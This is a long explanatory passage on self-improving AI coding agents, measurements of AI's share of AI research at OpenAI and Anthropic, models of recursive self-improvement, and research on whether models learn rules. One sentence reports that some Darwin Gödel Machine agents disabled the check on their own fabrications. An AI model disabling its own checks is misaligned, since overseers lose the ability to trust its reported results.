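|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 5 of 10 | 50% | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| A | Start | 6 of 10 | 60% | 12 of 30 | 40% |
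| A1 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| A2 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| B | Start | 4 of 10 | 40% | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 8 of 10 | 80% | 8 of 10 | 80% |

By clade score, B is a better parent than A, even though A's own score is higher, because both of B's children did better than B and both of A's did worse than A. B's clade score of 60 per cent is still lower than the score of its best descendant, B2. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing strong agents more often. If B2 had attempted 30 tasks and passed 24, B's clade score would be 34 out of 50, or 68 per cent.

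The system chooses parents at random, favouring those with high clade scores. It also tests agents on one task at a time, so it need not run a full round of tests on a new agent that fails the first few. Its clade scores predicted descendants' success much better than the other systems' ratings did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues calculated these correlations after excluding results that would have revealed the answer.

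Better prediction reduced the computing time the search needed, but it is less clear that it produced better agents. All three systems started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent (32) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0 per cent (30). Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, a difference that is harder to dismiss, although running many steps in parallel contributed to it.

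Wang and colleagues compared an agent produced by a longer search with SWE-agent, a leading harness designed by human specialists. Both ran on GPT-5 mini and attempted 207 tasks that the search had not used. The evolved agent solved 40.1 per cent and SWE-agent 39.6 per cent, a difference of one task. For this kind of work, then, AI had designed a harness about as good as the specialists' one.

### When the method of improvement can change too

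The Darwin Gödel Machine still diagnoses failures and chooses what to change by following instructions that people wrote and its agents cannot edit. That is tolerable in programming, where the task and the self-editing call for similar skills. But in *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not make it better at editing its own code. Jenny Zhang, who also co-led the Darwin Gödel Machine project, worked on *Hyperagents* with a largely different team, which first released the paper with her in March 2026 and revised it in November.

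A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks outside ordinary software engineering. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on getting the robot to walk and were then tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests over five runs.

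| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and guessing would be right about half the time if accepted and rejected papers were equally common. A fairer comparison is with the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task, and the differences from that version were not statistically significant. Hyperagents did for themselves roughly what people had to do by hand for the older system,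 which is an advance even without significantly higher scores.

The meta agents also added code that was not specific to either task. It tracked performance over time and stored conclusions and plans. One note recorded that an earlier change had made the reviewer accept 94 per cent of papers, and a later note contained a plan for stricter rejection criteria.

To test whether such habits carry over, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent. The median gain was zero for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Chen and colleagues objected that this test had moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so it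 could not show which one produced the gain. The November version of *Hyperagents* reports tests of each separately, with a gain of 0.620 from moving only the meta agent and 0.100 from moving only the task agent.

This comes close to directly showing that an AI system became better at improving AI systems, because both meta agents started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. But the starting score was again zero because the answers were wrongly formatted, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The head start also shrank once the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

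Comparisons this direct are rare. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement and claimed a better method of improving, but only four had tested an earlier and a later method from identical starting points with equal resources. In one of the four, on a system called MetaRSI, the original method added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control with a fixed editor is weaker evidence that a later method works better. Letting the editor change helped over a whole run, but the two runs involved different agents, so the control can't show that a later editor would beat an earlier one on the same agent.

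Most attempted changes are still poor. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) used hyperagents as a baseline in coding, and typically only 5 per cent of new versions solved enough preliminary tasks (four out of ten) to reach full testing. Adding a component that predicts the effect of a change before the agent makes it raised that share to 45 per cent.

### Editing the harness and changing the weights

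These systems edited only the harness and left the underlying model unchanged. Harness edits take effect at once, are easy to undo, and may work with another model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did. They can get more out of the model by giving it better tools, a second attempt or a record of past mistakes, but they don't add knowledge or skills to its weights. Training changes the weights and can give a model skills that it lacked in any harness, but people can't check the result line by line as they can with a harness edit, and gains in one skill may come with losses in others.

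A payroll agent could edit its harness to check every total twice. But if its model consistently misread a certain kind of contract, a second reading by the same model would probably repeat the mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the Darwin Gödel Machine is limited by its underlying model, and left rewriting the training program for future work. Wang and colleagues likewise treat the weights as "fixed hardware".

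A sceptic can therefore say that these systems change only the software around a fixed model, and that they do so to raise a score people chose. Even in *Hyperagents*, the system could not change the model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it also could not change how parents were chosen.

Supporters reply that an agent that becomes a better programmer can use that skill to edit its own code, even if the model inside it stays the same. The controls with a fixed editor support this. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) adds that new tools and workflows can change an agent's effective architecture without any change to the model. Harness edits can be substantial, but a gain in coding does not always bring a similar gain in self-editing. Wang and colleagues found that high-scoring agents did not reliably have high-scoring descendants.

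A weaker objection is that people chose the test. People also write the Gödel machine's initial goal, and employees seldom set their own targets. Some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine also disabled the check on their own fabrications, which is a good reason to prevent an agent from altering its scoring.

These experiments show that AI agents can rewrite the harness, the software around a model, and even the procedure by which they rewrite it, and become measurably better at tasks that people set. The agents did not redesign the model itself, although other researchers have built models that write their own training data, and AI also contributes to laboratories' research on new models. Harness editing is also hard to apply to an ordinary job. In the comparison between the Huxley-Gödel Machine and its rivals, each system could make 800 graded attempts at tasks. Programming tasks can be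 graded automatically, but a person still has to judge a floor plan or a research proposal.

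## How much of the work of improving AI is done by AI?

An agent that edits its own harness still runs on the same model. To make a new model, staff at AI companies gather data, write training code, run experiments and decide which changes go into the next training run. Agents now do a large share of this work. They write most of Anthropic's code, and they finish, without human intervention, nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. People still decide what to work on and which results to believe. It is harder to tell how much the agents' work speeds up AI's improvement, because companies mostly publish figures on activity and keep much of the evidence on progress confidential.

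### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. By "intern" it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

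By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour. OpenAI calculated this by adding up the hours that agents spent running and dividing by eight to get workdays. At that ratio, when 100 people work eight hours each, agents run for a total of 2,480 hours. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours adds three agent workdays, even if all four are stuck on the same bug. Jungco (2026) warned in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* against reading the figure as three extra researchers.

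OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed. It groups tasks by the time a person would probably need and uses an AI classifier to judge the results, leaving out tasks whose outcome is unclear. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, updated the method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

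Agents did surprisingly well on the longer tasks. If each were equivalent to two shorter tasks with independent chances of success, agents would finish only about 21 per cent (0.46 × 0.46). One possible reason is that researchers assign long tasks only when they expect an agent to succeed. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, so the rise doesn't show how much agents' ability improved.

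Agents did best at watching training runs for problems, succeeding without help 79 per cent of the time between August and mid-October. They succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's staff also report that agents are good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell during 2026. AI took over this task for one team, whose members stopped holding office hours and spent the time on other improvements.

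Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. People set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's position in November was that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

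Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports similar figures. It says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

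Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

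Anthropic also tests research skill more directly. It asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These results depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times faster.

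In another project, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

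### Why code and agent hours do not measure progress

More code is not necessarily better, since an agent may write 500 new lines where an experienced engineer would have reused 20 old ones. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speedup for engineers. The amount of text generated is an even less direct measure of results. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much output, measured in word fragments, in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the amount of research done is very unlikely to have grown as much.

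Even a perfect measure of coding would not cover the rest of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI did all the coding instantly, the week's work would still take 28 hours, so the researcher would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

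### The price of a 1 per cent improvement

A better measure would compare what agents and people achieve on the same research problem for the same money. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their inventions also work on larger models. According to an earlier note by METR (2026), the developers of frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 have adopted Muon, a method from the contest for adjusting a model's weights.

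METR first estimated how much human labour progress takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8 per cent. That is about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. An AI judge that read all the submitted code estimated 10 hours, which METR raised to 16 because the judge's estimates were lower than the contributors' own figures. At $150 an hour, a 1 per cent improvement costs roughly $2,500 in labour.

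METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and five days to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 one of about 1 per cent, or roughly one second each. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have produced an improvement of about 4 per cent.

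Agents were better value than people on a small budget, because they found their easy improvements early. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which agent and person achieve equal progress. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is based on two interviews and an AI judge. If people could achieve a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

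The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was when GPT-5.5 overhauled the code that feeds data to the chips after studying the timing of each training step. The maintainer would have rejected other changes as brittle, such as one that stopped updating part of the network just before it reached the target.

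Newer models do much better, although on a different version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect gave 18 models a baseline of 3,290 steps to improve on. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect found that every successful technique resembled one already in the research literature.

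### When the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

If better AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research again. In July 2026, two METR researchers and seven other economists modelled this loop in the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a summary, the two METR researchers say they avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to fully autonomous growth. They ask instead how strong the feedback is.

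An invented example shows why the strength matters. Suppose AI improves in equal steps and the first takes 12 months. Ideas become harder to find, so each step needs 1.3 times as much research as the one before, but each step also makes research faster by some factor. Then

time for the next step = time for the last step × 1.3 ÷ speed factor.

Progress accelerates if the speed factor is above 1.3 and slows if it is below. The table shows how many months each step takes for three speed factors. In the last column, half of the research is experiments that AI cannot shorten, and the other half is human labour that becomes three times as fast with every step.

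| Step | Speed factor 1.5 | Speed factor 1.3 | Speed factor 1.1 | Only labour speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 17.3 |

With a factor of 1.5, infinitely many steps would fit into seven and a half years. That is impossible, so eventually the factor would have to fall or ideas would have to start getting harder to find at a faster rate. In the last column, progress speeds up once and then fades, because AI soon makes the labour almost instant and there is little time left to save. After two steps, this case looks exactly like the runaway case, so we can't tell from a year or two of acceleration which case we are in. Real companies also hire people and buy chips, which can sustain progress even when the feedback from AI is too weak to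 sustain it alone.

METR's co-authors list several things that could cut short an acceleration in AI progress, including shortages of data, experiments and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of their model is how much algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods of building and training models, speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

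### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR has since looked for the acceleration inside Anthropic, spending 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

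According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in AI progress, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It suspected that the acceleration was strongest in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a verifier can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. METR's estimate likewise applies to well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for messier work.

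Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because a model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and its training compute. Suppose algorithms used to supply 60 units of progress for every 40 from compute. To double the total to 200 while compute still supplies 40, algorithms must supply 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses a range of two to three times.

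Cotra then assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important and that more of one can make up for less of the other. With computing fixed, the speed of research would rise with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed would take nine times the labour. Ideas have also become harder to find, so Cotra puts the current speedup of researchers at perhaps tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

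Answers from OpenAI's researchers suggest a much smaller effect. In response to a hypothetical question for the November report, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. For a team of ten, this means six people with the agents are worth about as much as ten without them, a speedup of about 1.7 times per person. The full effect of agents could be larger, because a team that lost the frontier agents might still have older ones. But estimates from 1.7 to 10 are too far apart to show whether the loop can sustain itself.

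### Compute or judgement as the bottleneck

Under Cotra's square-root rule, the speed-up has no upper limit, because enough labour can always compensate for missing chips. But in the last column of the table, research can at most double in speed without more computing power. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones identifies three things that determine how much AI accelerates a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong such bottlenecks are.

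OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are scarce. When security restrictions cut the computing available for one kind of training on its Astra models, researchers shifted about 85 per cent of that amount to other models within a week, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. But a contributor to the NanoGPT contest told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". That is more plausible for a model that trains in two minutes than for a frontier model, where testing an idea may cost millions of dollars. Epoch AI also points to limits on how much research effort a field can use at once. A thousand agents can't finish a thousand-day project in a day if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

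Others think human judgement is the scarcer input. Anthropic uses the term "research taste" for knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. To test part of this, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge and able to see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. For the best model from November 2025, the figure was 51 per cent. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

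*Does AI speed up research?* describes a METR model in which such an agent is like an apple-picking robot. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but it can't reach the higher ones however long it works. If the best research ideas are like the high apples, each additional hour of agent work will produce less.

Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at much of that work. Even if AI never acquires good research taste, each person could direct far more experiments than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. METR's assessment makes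 a sudden halt over the next year less likely, but Anthropic's staff already have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and people still have to choose among them.

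## Do AI models learn rules or only store examples?

A system that only stored examples could repeat old answers but would fail on new cases, which most jobs produce every week. Small networks, which researchers can take apart to see how they work, can learn exact rules from examples alone, so learning new logic and taking in more data are not always alternatives. Large language models also go beyond their examples, though less reliably, and researchers disagree about how much new reasoning they gain from reinforcement learning.

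### How a lookup table differs from a rule

A lookup table stores the answer to each case someone has entered, while a rule is a method for working out the answer. Both give the same answer for every case in the table, so only new cases can show which one a system uses.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ran this test with addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained a small neural network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50.

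A table of the training sums would not contain the answers to the others, and a guess would be right once in 113 times. If the training sums were a random selection, even a table that used the fact that 100 + 50 equals 50 + 100 would cover only about 30 per cent of the unseen sums. At first the network behaved like a table, soon getting every training sum right but doing badly on the unseen ones. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

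### The rule inside the network

Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights and worked out how the network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. It converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a position on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. It combines the positions of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
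3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single value of k would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. If all five values count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

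Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the error much larger. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the rest was unnecessary.

The network had started to build the rule long before its test scores improved. It memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes, gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, and then discarded the memorised answers. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that continually shrinks the weights, drove this change because one compact method needs smaller weights than thousands of separate answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never went from memorising answers to using the rule.

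Nobody gave the network any trigonometry, so it learned the rule from data alone. But the rule is narrow, because the network has only 113 input symbols. It can't process 200 + 300, or sums on a clock with 127 hours.

Other networks have learned other rules. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on multiplication modulo a prime turns it into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, so networks can learn different methods for the same sums.

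### Familiar problems with unfamiliar details

Nobody can read a large language model's rules from its weights this completely, so researchers have altered familiar tasks to see whether models still succeed. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, after checking that the models knew how to count in each base. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives the example of 75 + 48 in base 9. First, 5 + 8 is 14 (one nine and four ones), so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 is 13, and the answer is 134. Someone who added in base 10 out of habit would write 123.

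GPT-4 and other models of 2023 did substantially worse on 11 tasks with changed rules than on the ordinary versions. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they had some abstract skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer. This matters at work because employers often have house rules that contradict common practice. For example, a bookkeeper whose company starts its financial year in July can't assume that it starts in January.

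Later models closed some of these gaps. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base, in a test of number bases in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025). *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) reported that models could solve letter analogies with scrambled alphabets, though critics had argued that they could do so only with the normal alphabet. Models can also pick up a false rule from their context. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how they continue a series such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, where following the pattern gives 3 + 3 = 7.

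Models still struggled with harder versions in 2025. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and has just turned 5 into 12. To say what it would have returned for 8, you must first infer that the hidden number is 7. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and another reasoning model were almost perfect on coding questions that did not need this backward step, but scored below half on those that did. By June 2026, *PrologMCP* (2026) found that reasoning models stayed accurate as chains of logical inference grew longer, although an unusual meaning of "not" may still have caused errors. Models seem to have become better at overriding old habits, but those habits have not disappeared.

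### What happened when researchers changed the numbers

In another test, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) took 100 primary-school word problems from a popular benchmark and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the method needed to solve them. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on all of them. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. The originals may have leaked into the models' training data.

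Adding an irrelevant clause to a question reduced accuracy more, by up to 65 per cent. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and 10 of the afternoon rolls are slightly darker than the others. The total is still 70, but a model that has learned to use every number in a question may subtract 10. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training rather than reasoning formally.

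Later work has weakened the result for changed numbers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With 100 original problems, the standard error of a score near 80 per cent can be up to 4 points, so a small drop may be due to chance. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which made the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this explained half of the remaining significant cases. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses, so that finding stands for the models of 2024. It also matters more for office work, where people seldom receive only the information they need.

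### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short rule solves it for any number of disks, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, to 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed beyond about eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that the models also wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

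The longer an answer is, the more likely a model is to make a mistake in it. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 77 per cent of the time, but will almost never complete the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) therefore asked some of the same models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

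Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The length of the solutions can't fully explain the models' failures, because they also failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. But the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it without working it out. The dispute shows that knowing a rule and applying it thousands of times without a mistake are different abilities. In many jobs, ordinary software can handle the repetition. For example, a payroll clerk who knows how to set up the spreadsheet doesn't need to calculate 30,000 payslips by hand.

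### How pass@k works

Reinforcement learning changed the argument because the model learns from its own attempts. If it learns to solve problems it could never solve before, it has gained something that was not in its examples. But training might only make the model more likely to give answers it already produced occasionally. To find out, researchers compare the trained model with the base model it started from, giving both many attempts at each problem.

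They measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has the same chance s of success, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds in 4 per cent of its attempts has a 48 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a 99.5 per cent chance in 128. For a whole test, researchers average this chance over the problems. In the invented example below, the test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves B.

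| Attempts (k) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 27.6% | 54.5% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model far better on the first attempt, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model can solve both if it has enough attempts.

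### The case that training only brings out what was there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

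With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent but did not create new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, did let the model solve more problems.

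A common method of reinforcement learning has a built-in limit that helps to explain this. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and every attempt receives

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

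Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns least from the problems that most require something new.

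A later experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by changing only a few of its choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from a demanding school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on these problems. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice of word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning once steered in the right direction. But it did not make those choices by itself, and knowing when to check or change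 course is a large part of reasoning well.

### The case for new abilities

Researchers who disagree with Yue and colleagues say most of these tests covered subjects that base models already know well. Researchers at Nvidia developed ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and includes steps to keep the model's attempts varied. They reported new abilities on puzzles the base model did badly on.

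*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested ProRL's models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Chance would move some questions in each direction, but it is unlikely to produce so large a difference. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent with one attempt, and the base model scored 4 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the ProRL model scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent. ProRL therefore added some abilities but lost a larger number.

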